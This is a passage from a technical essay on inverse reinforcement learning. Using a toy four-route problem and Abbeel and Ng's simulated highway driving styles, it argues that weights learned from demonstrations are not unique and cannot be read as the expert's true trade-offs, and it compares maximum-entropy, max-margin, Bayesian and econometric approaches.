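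Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use the individual trips. Their method takes a fixed number of intentions and starts with a random weight vector for each. It computes the probability that each trip came from each intention, then adjusts each intention's weights to make its likely trips more probable, and repeats both steps. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) speeds up this kind of method by first grouping the demonstrations by their features. Both methods produce a separate weight vector for each intention, and the usual ambiguity applies to each vector.

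Averaging the weights makes sense in one case, when the learner is uncertain which weights the driver currently has. Suppose the learner thinks they are equally likely to be (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5). Policy C then has the highest expected reward, because it is the best policy under the average weights, (0.7, 0.3). Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use this rule for a new trip whose intention is uncertain. The average tells the learner which policy to choose, but the driver may never have those weights.

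Combining different people's trips can make the weights look certain when they are wrong. Suppose one driver has weights of (0.9, 0.1) and always takes B, and another has weights of (0.5, 0.5) and always takes C. Their combined feature expectations are (0.9, 0.3), the same as those of the earlier expert who tosses a coin between B and C. If we treat the two drivers as that single expert, we infer that the ratio of the comfort weight to the speed weight is exactly 1/3, but their true ratios are 1/9 and 1.

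A group may still share some underlying preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2020) assumes that each teacher's weights are a common vector w* plus random noise, and that each teacher acts optimally under their own weights. It shows that with enough teachers and long enough recordings, feature matching performs almost as well under w* as picking a random teacher for each trip and copying them throughout. With Gaussian noise, the expected loss compared with the best policy under w* is at most proportional to the number of features times the standard deviation of the noise. Adding teachers doesn't remove this loss, because some teachers follow policies that are worse under w*.

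Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that one can't always tell from the proportions in such a group which policy is best under w*. Their example has one state, three actions and two possible vectors w* with different best actions. Under either vector, noise makes each action optimal for exactly a third of the teachers, so even somebody who knew the exact policies of infinitely many teachers couldn't tell which vector the group shares.

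## Reading the published driving weights as the expert's trade-offs

Researchers often describe the weights that a learner finds as the expert's preferences. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the field as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, and describes a helicopter experiment as learning an expert operator's preferences over 24 features. *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) presents an algorithm that can "automatically infer good trade-offs between the different costs" from a few demonstrations with a robotic car. These "good trade-offs" could be settings that make the car drive well, or the priorities of the person who drove it in the demonstrations.

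Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper allows a test of the stronger reading, because it lists the weights from a driving experiment and describes what each driver was trying to do.

### From weights to trade-offs in four steps

The argument for reading weights as preferences has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The expert maximises a reward that is linear in the named features.
2. The returned weight vector makes the expert's behaviour optimal.
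3. Apart from scale, no other weight vector does.
4. Therefore, the ratios of the returned weights are the expert's trade-offs.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. An expert who maximises a linear reward behaves optimally under the true weights w*. If w* is the only vector, up to scale, under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, and the algorithm has returned such a vector, then it has returned a positive multiple of w*, which leaves every ratio between the weights unchanged.

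The performance guarantee requires the reward to be linear in the features, but it doesn't require the expert to maximise that reward. Abbeel and Ng consider linearity a mild assumption if there are enough features. Any reward is linear if every combination of state and action has its own feature. But adding features makes a unique weight vector less likely. With the 15 features in the driving experiment, the expert's behaviour would have to determine 14 independent ratios between weights.

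The algorithms don't ensure that the expert's behaviour is optimal under the returned vector, because a policy that isn't on the list yet may score higher. In the four-route run from B, for example, D scores higher than the expert's route C under the first vector.

This premise can still hold approximately. Suppose a person picks a policy π̃ from the list, and w is the weight vector that produced it. π̃ is optimal under w, so the expert can't earn more reward than π̃ does. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the expert earns at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μE‖₂ less. The expert is therefore nearly optimal under w if π̃'s feature expectations closely match the expert's.

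The theory gives no reason to think the weights are unique. The driver who takes C behaves optimally under every ratio of comfort weight to speed weight from 1/3 to 2, so a returned ratio of 1 is consistent with the driver's choice but may not be the driver's own ratio.

The argument does work for some experts, such as the earlier one who chooses C nine times in ten and B otherwise. If this expert is acting optimally, only a ratio of 1/3 fits. Once max-margin has found A, C and B, its margin is zero, and only the zero vector and weight vectors with a ratio of 1/3 achieve it. If the solver returns a nonzero vector, its ratio is therefore the expert's true trade-off. But the algorithm stops there, without planning with that vector. The vectors it did plan with had ratios of 0.66 and −1.33.

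### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng wrote a simulator of a three-lane highway. The learner's car always travels at 25 metres per second, which is faster than all the other cars. Three of its five actions steer it smoothly to one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road on the left or the right, where it continues parallel to the traffic. Since the car can't brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision.

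Five of the 15 features record the car's position, which is one of the three lanes or one of the two roadsides. The other ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, rounded to whole car lengths from −7 to +2, where 0 is a collision.

One of the two researchers demonstrated each of these styles for two minutes:

- Nice: avoid collisions above all, and otherwise prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
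- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars.
- Right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but return to the right lane to hit cars.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, which means crashing into those in the way.

Each demonstration has 1,200 samples, recorded by the simulator at ten per second. For each driving style, the algorithm ran for 30 iterations, solving a simplified version of the driving problem each time and producing up to 30 weight vectors. Abbeel and Ng then inspected the resulting policies, selected one, and printed the weights that had produced it. The printed weights are therefore a by-product of choosing a policy by how it drives.

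Judging by how the driving looked, the selected policies imitated every style. Abbeel and Ng couldn't measure performance under the true reward, because nobody had specified one. They published results for the six of the 15 features they considered most interesting. This table gives the driver's figures and the weights, plus an added column for the sum over the five positions.

| Style | | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right | Sum of positions |
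|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nice | driver | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 | 0.9999 |
| | weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 | −0.0001 |
| 2. Nasty | driver | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |
| | weight | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 | 0.0001 |
| 3. Right lane nice | driver | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.7058 | 0.2908 | 0.9999 |
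| | weight | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 | 0.0000 |
| 4. Right lane nasty | driver | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 | 0.9999 |
| | weight | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 | 0.0000 |
| 5. Middle lane | driver | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |
| | weight | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 | 0.0000 |

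Every driver entry is a whole number of samples divided by 1,200, so these figures appear to be undiscounted shares of time. The 0.0600 for collisions in the middle-lane style is 72 samples, or 7.2 seconds. The figures 0.7058 and 0.2908 appear in both right-lane styles, with the right lane and the roadside swapped. Two separate drives would rarely produce this by chance, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. The selected policy for the nasty right-lane style spent 73 per cent of its time off the road and 27 per cent in the right lane, close to the driver's printed figures.

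Abbeel and Ng write that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights" that the algorithm finds, but add that the values generally make intuitive sense. Their example is the "nice" driving style, where collisions and driving off the road have negative weights and the right lane has a larger positive weight than the other lanes.

The selected policies vary in how closely they match the drivers. On the six printed features, the distance between policy and driver is 0.006 for the middle-lane style, between 0.04 and 0.05 for three others, and 0.19 for the nasty style. The nasty policy spent 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane, compared with the driver's 47 per cent, and 13.3 per cent of its time colliding, compared with the driver's 11.7 per cent. The driver was supposed to hit as many cars as possible, but if the difference in collisions isn't just chance, the driver wasn't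 maximising them.

### Position weights that add up to zero

In every style, the five position weights add up to zero, to within a rounding error of 0.0001. For the middle-lane driver, the four negative weights are −0.0108, −0.2765, −0.5099 and −0.0154. They add up to −0.8126, and the weight on the middle lane is 0.8126.

We would expect these sums if the weights come from subtracting the comparison point's feature expectations from the driver's. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so its shares of time in them add up to 1. The comparison point's shares also add up to 1, so the differences between the two sets must add up to 0. Rescaling the differences doesn't change this.

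A sum of zero doesn't prove that the weights are wrong. As with the 64 regions in the grid experiment, we could shift any driver's true position weights by a constant until they add up to zero, without affecting the driving. But it does mean that the algorithm, and not the driver, determined the level of the position weights. Adding 0.0439 to each position weight of the nice driver gives these values:

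| | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed weights | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Shifted weights | 0.0000 | 0.0516 | 0.0517 | 0.0757 | 0.0404 |

Both rows lead to the same driving, but driving off the road on the right has a negative weight in one and a positive weight in the other. The ratio of the right-lane weight to the middle-lane weight falls from 4.1 to 1.5. Only the differences between position weights, such as the 0.0240 between the right and middle lanes, stay the same. Even if the algorithm had found this driver's true preferences, the ratio of two printed position weights wouldn't measure a trade-off.

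### The driver who never left the middle lane

The middle-lane driver spent all 1,200 samples in the middle lane, but the right lane has a weight of −0.51 and the left lane only −0.28. Read as preferences, these weights imply that the driver dislikes the right lane nearly twice as much as the left. The right lane's weight is 1.32 below the middle lane's, and the left lane's is 1.09 below it, so the driver still appears to mind the right lane more when we compare differences.

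Nothing in the demonstration supports reading the published weights as the expert's trade-offs. Suppose the ten distance features have no weight, as the instruction to ignore other cars suggests. Staying in the middle lane is then the best policy whenever the middle lane has the highest of the five position weights. We could swap the weights on the left and right lanes, or raise the left lane's weight to 0.80, just below the middle lane's 0.81, and a driver with those preferences would still have driven the same way for the two minutes.

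The −0.51 and −0.28 must therefore have another source. Each weight is a positive multiple of the driver's share of time in that position minus the comparison point's share. The driver's share is zero in both the left and right lanes, which leaves

(weight on right lane) / (weight on left lane) = (comparison point's time in right lane) / (comparison point's time in left lane).

The ratio of the printed weights for the right and left lanes is 0.5099/0.2765, or about 1.84, so the weighted mix of policies that forms the comparison point spent about 1.84 times as long in the right lane as in the left. Of its time outside the middle lane, about 63 per cent was in the right lane, 34 per cent in the left lane, and the rest off the road. Abbeel and Ng don't report the comparison point, so these figures are inferred from the printed weights and from how both algorithms compute them. The nine unprinted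 features aren't needed, because the weight on a lane depends only on time spent in that lane. The mix's total time outside the middle lane can't be inferred, because the scale of the weights is unknown.

If the earlier policies had spent more time in the left lane than in the right, the left lane would have had the more negative weight, and the same driver would have seemed to dislike it more.

The same calculation applies wherever a driver spent no time in either of two positions. The nasty driver never left the road, but the weight for driving off the road is −0.1098 on the left and −0.0056 on the right. The instruction to hit as many cars as possible gives no reason to prefer one roadside to the other. The ratio of the weights implies that the comparison point spent about twenty times as long off the road on the left as on the right.

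### The driver who preferred the roadside

The driver in the right-lane-nasty style spent 71 per cent of the time off the road on the right and 29 per cent in the right lane. But the weight for the right lane, 0.0590, is slightly larger than the weight for being off the road on the right, 0.0564.

This makes sense if the weights record the differences that remain between the driver and the comparison point. The weight on collisions allows a rough estimate of those differences. The driver's share of collisions is 0.0600 and the comparison point's can't be below zero, so the difference is at most 0.0600. This difference corresponds to a weight of 0.1079, so a weight of 1 corresponds to a difference of at most 0.556 in the share of time. If the algorithm used the same time shares as the table, the comparison point's share off the road on the right was between

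0.7058 − 0.556 × 0.0564 = 0.674

and 0.7058. The same calculation gives between 0.258 and 0.291 for the right lane. The comparison point was therefore already spending most of its time off the road, like the driver. It fell short of the driver's time by almost the same amount in both positions, so they have almost the same weight. The driver's strongest habit doesn't stand out in the weights because the earlier policies had already matched it.

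The printed weights alone also can't explain the policy they produced. In the right lane, the car earns at least 0.0590 at every moment, and more when it hits something. Off the road on the right, it earns 0.0564. If these six features were the whole reward, the best policy would be to stay in the right lane, but under the selected policy the car spent 73 per cent of its time off the road. The nine distance features that Abbeel and Ng omitted from the table probably explain this, for example by penalising certain distances to the car ahead. The two weights differ by only 0.0026, so errors from solving a simplified version of the problem may also contribute.

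The missing weights may be much larger than the printed ones. Abbeel and Ng don't specify which of their two algorithms they used for the driving experiment, but the six weights printed for the middle-lane driver have a combined length of 0.9986, which is consistent with max-margin, since it gives every weight vector a length of 1. If they used max-margin for all five styles, then in each of the other four the nine missing weights have a combined length of at least 0.96, and the six printed weights have at most 0.27. Anyone inferring the driver's priorities from those four rows would then be relying on the smaller part of the reward.

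### Whether the signs are reliable

One could still trust the signs of the weights even if their sizes are arbitrary. The collision weights in the table support this view. They are negative for both drivers who avoided collisions, positive for both who sought them, and close to zero (0.0094) for the driver who ignored other cars.

Two of the drivers support this reading especially well. The right-lane-nasty driver and the middle-lane driver each spent 72 samples in collisions. But the right-lane-nasty driver was on the road for only 353 samples, so it spent about a fifth of that time colliding, compared with 6 per cent for the middle-lane driver. Their collision weights are 0.1079 and 0.0094 respectively, which seem to distinguish a driver who aims at other cars from one who merely fails to avoid them. Part of this gap may come from the different comparison points, but the weights are compatible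 with what the two drivers were trying to do.

The negative signs are weaker evidence. A driver who never collides has a collision share of zero, and no comparison point can have a smaller share, so the driver's share minus the comparison point's is zero or negative whatever the driver wants. Suppose a driver enjoys rough ground, always drives off the road on the right, and doesn't care about crashing. There are no other cars off the road, so this driver never hits one, and the algorithm will never give collisions a positive weight. If any of the earlier policies in the comparison point had a collision, the weight will be negative, and the driver will appear careful.

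The signs for the middle-lane driver are also forced. This driver was always in the middle lane, so that lane's weight can't be negative and the other four position weights can't be positive. Position weights that add up to zero must include a negative one unless all are zero, so a negative sign can't show that a driver dislikes a lane. The distance features may have the same problem. If exactly one of the ten is active at every moment, their weights also add up to zero, and the sign of the collision weight is meaningful only relative to the other distance weights.

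The middle-lane driver's collision weight is small and positive, which is wrong for someone who has no preference between hitting cars and missing them. The error is tiny, but anyone who reads only the signs would group this driver with the two who hit cars on purpose.

Syed and Schapire's method can't confirm the signs either, because it requires non-negative weights and so takes the signs as an input. Confirming a sign from behaviour means checking that it is the same in every weight vector consistent with that behaviour, and an algorithm that returns one vector doesn't do this.

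### Whether plausible weights are evidence

Another defence of this reading is that the weights have plausible signs. The collision weight is negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one, which would be surprising if the algorithm were returning arbitrary numbers.

Weights can differ from the expert's true preferences without being arbitrary. If a weight vector points from the feature expectations of earlier policies to those of the expert, it rewards whatever the expert does more than those policies and penalises whatever the expert does less. With features such as collisions and lanes, such weights will usually look sensible. In the four-route problem, the run from A gives the same plausible ratio of 0.75 for every driver who takes C, whether the driver's true ratio is 0.4, 0.75 or 1.9.

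Plausibility is also a weak test of the sizes of the weights, because the descriptions of the driving styles give only each driver's likes and dislikes, and sometimes their order. The printed position weights for the nice driver do follow the stated order of right lane, middle lane, left lane and off the road, although the middle and left lanes differ by only 0.0001, the smallest difference the table can show. If we take the sizes literally, a collision lowers the reward by 0.0767, and driving in the middle lane instead of the right lowers it by 0.0240, so a tenth of a second of collision is as bad as about a third of a second in the middle lane. Nobody whose highest priority is avoiding collisions would accept that trade-off. The missing distance weights might change the figure, but if so, the printed weights don't give the trade-off even approximately.

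The weights can also reflect habits that have little to do with the driver's priorities. On Arbital, Christiano observes that the method reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of a demonstration. The nice driver left the road on the right for 7.9 seconds and never on the left. The weight on driving off the road is −0.0035 on the right and −0.0439 on the left, although the description of the style treats both sides alike. A driver who prefers the right lane could have this habit while disliking both roadsides equally, because the right roadside is the closer escape.

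A stricter test would compare the learned weights with a known reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* advises against measuring the distance between two rewards directly and recommends the inverse learning error, which compares the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng couldn't calculate this for the driving styles because there was no true reward. Even an error of zero wouldn't support the uniqueness premise, because many incorrect weight vectors can produce a policy as good as the expert's.

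## Assumptions that single out one weight vector

If an expert always takes the best route, a cone of weight vectors is consistent with the expert's choices. Later methods narrow the cone by adding an assumption, usually about how the expert makes mistakes. Most return a single weight vector, which is the expert's own only if the assumption is true of that expert.

### Maximum entropy

Many distributions over paths can match the same expert's feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference between paths beyond what matching requires.

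When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has an exponential form. If f is the list of a path's feature totals, then

P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths. Two paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72.

The weights in this formula are Lagrange multipliers, as Gleave and Toyer explain. Maximising entropy subject to matching requires one multiplier for each feature, and these multipliers are the entries of w. Each one gives the rate at which the highest possible entropy falls as the expert's total of that feature rises. This calculation does not involve what the expert wants. We can interpret the multipliers as preferences only if we also assume that the expert is a noisy optimiser who actually chooses paths with these probabilities, taking good paths often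 and bad ones rarely.

Under that assumption, finding w means maximising the likelihood of the recorded paths. The log-likelihood of one path is w·f − log Z(w). The derivative of the first term with respect to w is f, and the derivative of log Z(w) is the average of f under the model. Averaged over the recorded paths, the gradient is therefore

μE − μ(w),

where μ(w) stands for the feature expectations under the model. The projection algorithm uses a difference of this kind as its weight vector. Here the difference only updates the weights, which can settle at a non-zero value when it vanishes. The log-likelihood is also concave, so if it has a single maximum, the starting point doesn't affect the answer.

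Randomness in the environment, such as traffic, complicates the method. The 2008 paper uses an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy of whole paths includes this randomness, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published a version that instead maximises causal entropy, which includes only the randomness in the expert's choice of action at each state.

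### One finite answer and one infinite one

Take the interior expert at (0.5, 0.4). With w = (0, 0), the four routes are equally probable and the averages are 0.45 for speed and 0.40 for comfort. The gradient is (0.05, 0), so only the weight on speed rises at first. That shifts trips away from D and lowers average comfort, so the weight on comfort has to rise too. The gradient reaches zero at w = (0.271, 0.097), a comfort-to-speed ratio of 0.36. The routes then have these shares:

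| Route | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 21.1% | 27.7% | 27.8% | 23.3% |

If the expert at this point were exactly optimal, its weights could only be zero. The exponential model treats the expert's shortfall as noise and so gives a single finite weight vector. Under the fitted weights, C is worth 0.276 and the expert's average trip is worth 0.175.

The length of w now matters. Multiplying these weights by 10 doesn't change which route is best, but it raises the probability of C from 28 to 46 per cent. As w gets longer, the expert it describes goes from barely distinguishing between routes to rarely taking a worse one.

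The averages can't be used to test the noise assumption, because each point inside the attainable set has some w that matches it. The earlier expert who takes C on half of all trips also has averages of (0.5, 0.4) and so gets the same weights, although the fitted model gives C a probability of only 28 per cent.

For a driver who always takes C, no finite weight vector matches the driver's feature averages. Finite weights give every route a positive probability, so the model's average never reaches the corner. The likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow in any fixed ratio strictly between 1/3 and 2. To get a finite answer, one has to add a penalty on large weights or stop the calculation early.

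Ziebart and colleagues mention a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁, which has a statistical justification. It corresponds to allowing for an error of a given size in each estimated feature expectation. If the allowance is λ for both features, the driver who always takes C gets these weights:

| Allowance λ | Weights (speed, comfort) | Comfort ÷ speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.24, 0) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (2.53, 2.11) | 0.83 |
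| 0.01 | (9.25, 8.84) | 0.96 |

With the largest allowance, the driver appears indifferent to comfort, and B would be a better route than C. As λ shrinks, the ratio approaches 1. When the weight vector is long, nearly all the remaining probability of a mistake is on the route closest in value to C. Widening the smallest gap in value then raises the likelihood most. The gaps to B and D are equal when speed and comfort have equal weight. The limit depends on where the other routes lie and is the same for every driver who always takes C.

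A stopping rule is no more informative. Suppose the calculation starts at w = (30, 15), where the model gives C a probability of 95 per cent and its feature expectations are 0.03 from the driver's. With a tolerance of 0.05, the calculation stops at once and returns the starting weights, whose ratio is 0.5.

No finite weights match the expert who tosses a coin between B and C either, because finite weights would give A and D some probability. But as the penalty shrinks, the ratio approaches 1/3, the only ratio that makes this expert optimal.

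In an extended abstract, Ziebart and colleagues write that their method "removes the ambiguity about reward functions". In the same passage, they promise nearly the expert's reward even when the exact reward function can't be recovered. That performance guarantee comes from matching, without the noise assumption. Removing the ambiguity depends on the noise assumption and, for an expert who never strays from C, on the penalty as well.

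### Directions without curvature

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) work out which weights can be recovered from a noisy expert's behavior and how quickly. Their learner solves the minimax problem between weights and policies, but adds a bonus of β times the entropy of the policy's choices. The bonus makes the best policy for each reward unique. For a linear reward with weights w, let J*(w) be the highest achievable total of reward and bonus. In the four-route problem with β = 1, J*(w) is log Z(w).

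The gradient of J* gives the feature expectations of the best policy, and the Hessian of J*, its matrix of second derivatives, measures curvature. For a single choice with β = 1, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the features. In a longer task, the curvature in a direction ξ adds up, over the steps of the trip, the average squared effect of each choice of action on the expected future total of ξ·φ. This curvature is zero exactly when none of the driver's choices affects that expected total.

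Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two weight vectors produce the same distribution over trips if and only if their difference lies in the kernel of the Hessian, the set of directions with zero curvature. The kernel is the same at every w, so the undetectable directions don't depend on the expert's priorities. In the four-route problem, the kernel contains only the zero vector when speed and comfort are the only features, but adding discomfort as a third feature puts (0, 1, 1) in it. The five position features of Abbeel and Ng's highway also put a nonzero vector in the kernel.

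Ziebart and colleagues' largest application also seems to allow weight changes that leave every route's cost the same. They collected over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted weights for 22 road features. They then converted the weights on turns and road types into seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. The features classify every road segment by type, speed and number of lanes. If each segment belongs to exactly one class of each kind, a route's total mileage is the same whether it is summed over road types or over speed classes. Adding one second per mile to every road type and subtracting one from every speed class then changes no route's cost, so the drivers' choices can't determine how the cost of a mile divides between its road type and its speed.

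In the remaining directions, more data reduces the error in the weights at a known rate. Suppose the learner has n independent trips and the Hessian has no zero directions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error, with each direction scaled by its curvature, falls in proportion to 1/n, so the error falls as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the expert follows the model.

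For the interior expert with β = 1, the usual large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 0.075 for speed and 0.081 for comfort after 1,000 trips. The estimated comfort weight is 0.10, so the true weight could easily be zero. Reducing the errors to about 0.008 takes 100,000 trips.

The rate also assumes that the curvature isn't tiny. At the interior expert's weights, the smallest curvature is 0.12. A driver with weights (30, 15) takes D about once in 70 million trips, and the curvature in the direction (3, 1) is about 6 billionths. The number of trips the theorem requires grows at least in inverse proportion to the smallest curvature. An expert who almost never makes mistakes therefore reveals very little about the ratio, although the weights are unique in principle.

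Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for the possibility that no weight vector explains the expert. In that case, their estimate converges to the vector whose predicted trips come closest to the expert's. Their convergence rate measures how fast the estimate approaches this best fit, which may differ from what the expert values.

### Moods, potentials and anchors

Economists had used the same model for decades to study choices such as when to replace a bus engine. In their version, called dynamic discrete choice, each option's value has a known part and a random part that the person sees but the observer doesn't. The person always picks the option with the highest total value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution with the right scale and mean, this model produces exactly the same choices as maximum entropy.

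The driver at (0.5, 0.4) may therefore be careless, or may have good reasons each day that nobody recorded, such as a parcel to deliver near route D. The recorded choices can't distinguish these two explanations. They also can't determine the absolute size of the weights, because doubling both the weights and the random parts leaves every choice the same.

If the reward can depend on actions as well as states, the noise assumption leaves one more source of non-uniqueness, the potential shaping described earlier. Kang restates a result from econometrics that two rewards produce the same noisy policy if and only if they differ by such a potential.

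The economists remove it with an anchor, an action in each state whose reward they treat as known. Suppose action a₀ has reward 0 in state s. The expert's probabilities π then determine the value V of each state through

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ · (expected V of the next state after a₀),

and the reward of any action follows from

r(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) − γ · (expected V of the next state after a).

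A driver on a two-lane road can choose either lane at every step, with γ = 0.9. From the left lane, the driver moves right half the time. From the right lane, the driver stays 80 per cent of the time. If staying in a lane has reward 0, the left lane's value satisfies V = 0.693 + 0.9V, so V = 6.93. The right lane's value is 2.23. The reward for moving right is then 6.93 − 0.69 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 4.23. The next table compares this anchor with the opposite one.

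| Anchor | Stay left | Move right | Stay right | Move left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying has reward 0 | 0 | 4.23 | 0 | −5.62 |
| Changing lanes has reward 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Both rows produce the same driving. Read literally, the top row describes someone who enjoys moving right, hates moving left and gets nothing from being in either lane, while the bottom row describes someone who doesn't mind changing lanes and finds staying in the right lane about twice as rewarding as staying in the left.

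Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is a good reason to use it for prediction, but the numbers it produces match the driver's actual rewards only if the reward assigned to the anchor is correct. In the bus-engine study, the economist could specify the cost of a new engine as part of the model, but nobody has a comparable figure for staying in a lane.

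Another way to remove the freedom is to make the reward depend only on the state, as Abbeel and Ng do. Kang notes that such a reward is unique up to a constant if the transitions meet a certain condition. Unlike an anchor, this assumption limits the behaviour that the reward can produce. On the two-lane road, the next lane depends only on the driver's choice, so a reward for lanes alone would make the driver equally likely to choose the right lane from either lane. Our driver chooses it 50 per cent of the time from the left and 80 per cent from the right, so no reward of this kind fits. If the driver chose it 80 per cent of the time from both lanes, such a reward would fit, with the right lane worth 1.54 more per step than the left.

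Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) also tries to learn the split between reward and potential. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, using a score that contains a reward term and a potential term. Kang shows that even at an exact solution with deterministic transitions, the score only equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which the recorded choices already provide. Recovering a reward from the score requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that the transition graph connects the states suitably. Without these conditions, a potential can again be added to the reward.

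### The smallest weights with a wide enough margin

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) look for the shortest weight vector under which the expert's path beats every alternative by a required margin, without assuming anything about noise. The margin grows with a loss, which measures how bad it would be to take the alternative instead. For planning a path across a map, a natural loss is the number of places on the alternative path that the expert didn't visit.

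In the four-route problem with an expert who takes C, the method minimises ‖w‖₂² subject to

w·(μE − μⱼ) ≥ Lⱼ

for each other route j, where Lⱼ is its loss. If A, B and D all have a loss of 1, the answer is (2.5, 2.5). C then beats B and D by exactly 1 and A by 3.5. Changing the losses changes the answer:

| Loss on B | Loss on D | Weights (speed, comfort) | Comfort ÷ speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 1 |
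| 1 | 2 | (4, 3) | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | (3.5, 4.5) | 1.29 |

All three ratios explain the driver's choice. An engineer chooses the loss to specify which errors a planner should avoid most, and the driver may never have thought about how those errors rank.

New evidence can move the method's answer away from the true ratio. Suppose the driver's true ratio is 0.6 and all losses are 1. If the fifth route at (0.9, 0.4) opens, this driver still takes C, which narrows the range of possible ratios. But the method's answer moves from 1 to 1.5, because C now has to outscore a similar route that is slightly faster and less comfortable.

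Recorded experts don't always meet the required margins. Ratliff and colleagues therefore allow violations but penalise them, minimising the squared length of w plus the total penalty. The squared length makes the objective strongly convex, so it has exactly one minimum for any expert behaviour. For the interior expert, with the same loss on all four routes, that minimum is (0, 0). Ziebart and colleagues criticise the method for cases like this, where no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

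Minimizing the squared length also pulls the answer towards zero, although there is no particular reason to expect the expert's weights to be near zero. Ratliff and colleagues suggest pulling it towards a prior belief about the weights instead. In the four-route problem with losses of 1, a belief of (6, 4) already meets every constraint, so the method returns it unchanged, with a ratio of 0.67. The method also returns a belief of (4, 5) unchanged, with a ratio of 1.25. Engineers can also impose a trade-off directly, such as by requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

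Ratliff and colleagues prove that if some weight vector meets all the margins in a sequence of tasks, the total loss of the learner's plans grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of tasks. Their guarantee does not limit how far the learned weights can be from the expert's.

### A distribution over weights

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007) starts with a prior probability for every reward and updates it with the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer describe the result as a distribution over all rewards compatible with the data, provided the prior allowed them. They add that the method is hard to scale and that researchers have used it only in fairly simple environments.

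If the expert never errs, C has probability 1 under every weight vector inside its cone and 0 under every vector outside it. The update therefore removes the vectors outside the cone and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Ten thousand more trips along C would change nothing further. Any answer to a question about the ratio, such as whether comfort is likely to have more weight than speed, then depends on both the range from 1/3 to 2 and the prior.

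| Prior spreads probability evenly over | Probability that comfort has more weight |
|---|---|
| comfort ÷ speed | 60% |
| the angle of w | 41% |
| speed ÷ comfort | 20% |

Each of these priors could seem neutral. The priors in the top and bottom rows differ only in which feature is in the denominator, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the driver.

With a noisy expert, the distribution narrows as trips accumulate, which can mislead. Suppose the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the probability of a route is proportional to exp(10 w·φ). If the driver takes C every time, the distribution concentrates on the ratio that makes C most probable, about 0.92. At that ratio, the model still gives the other routes a combined probability of 21 per cent, so a hundred trips without an exception would be strong evidence against the assumed noise level. Raising the noise parameter above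 10 improves the fit and makes the likelihood almost flat across the cone again.

A distribution shows how uncertain the weights are, but many programs need one vector, and the best choice depends on its purpose. Any vector strictly inside the cone makes a driver choose C among these four routes. To report a ratio of the weights with the smallest worst-case error, the best value is the midpoint of its range. Comfort ÷ speed ranges from 1/3 to 2, so its midpoint is 1.17. Speed ÷ comfort ranges from 1/2 to 3, so its midpoint is 1.75, which implies a comfort-to-speed ratio of 0.57. Both values are sensible, and the driver's choices don't support one over the other.

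### Experts who don't follow the model

Skalse and Abate's objection applies to all these methods. Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how the expert turns reward into behaviour, and human experts may not follow the standard models. If the model is wrong, it can give a unique but incorrect answer, which more data will not correct.

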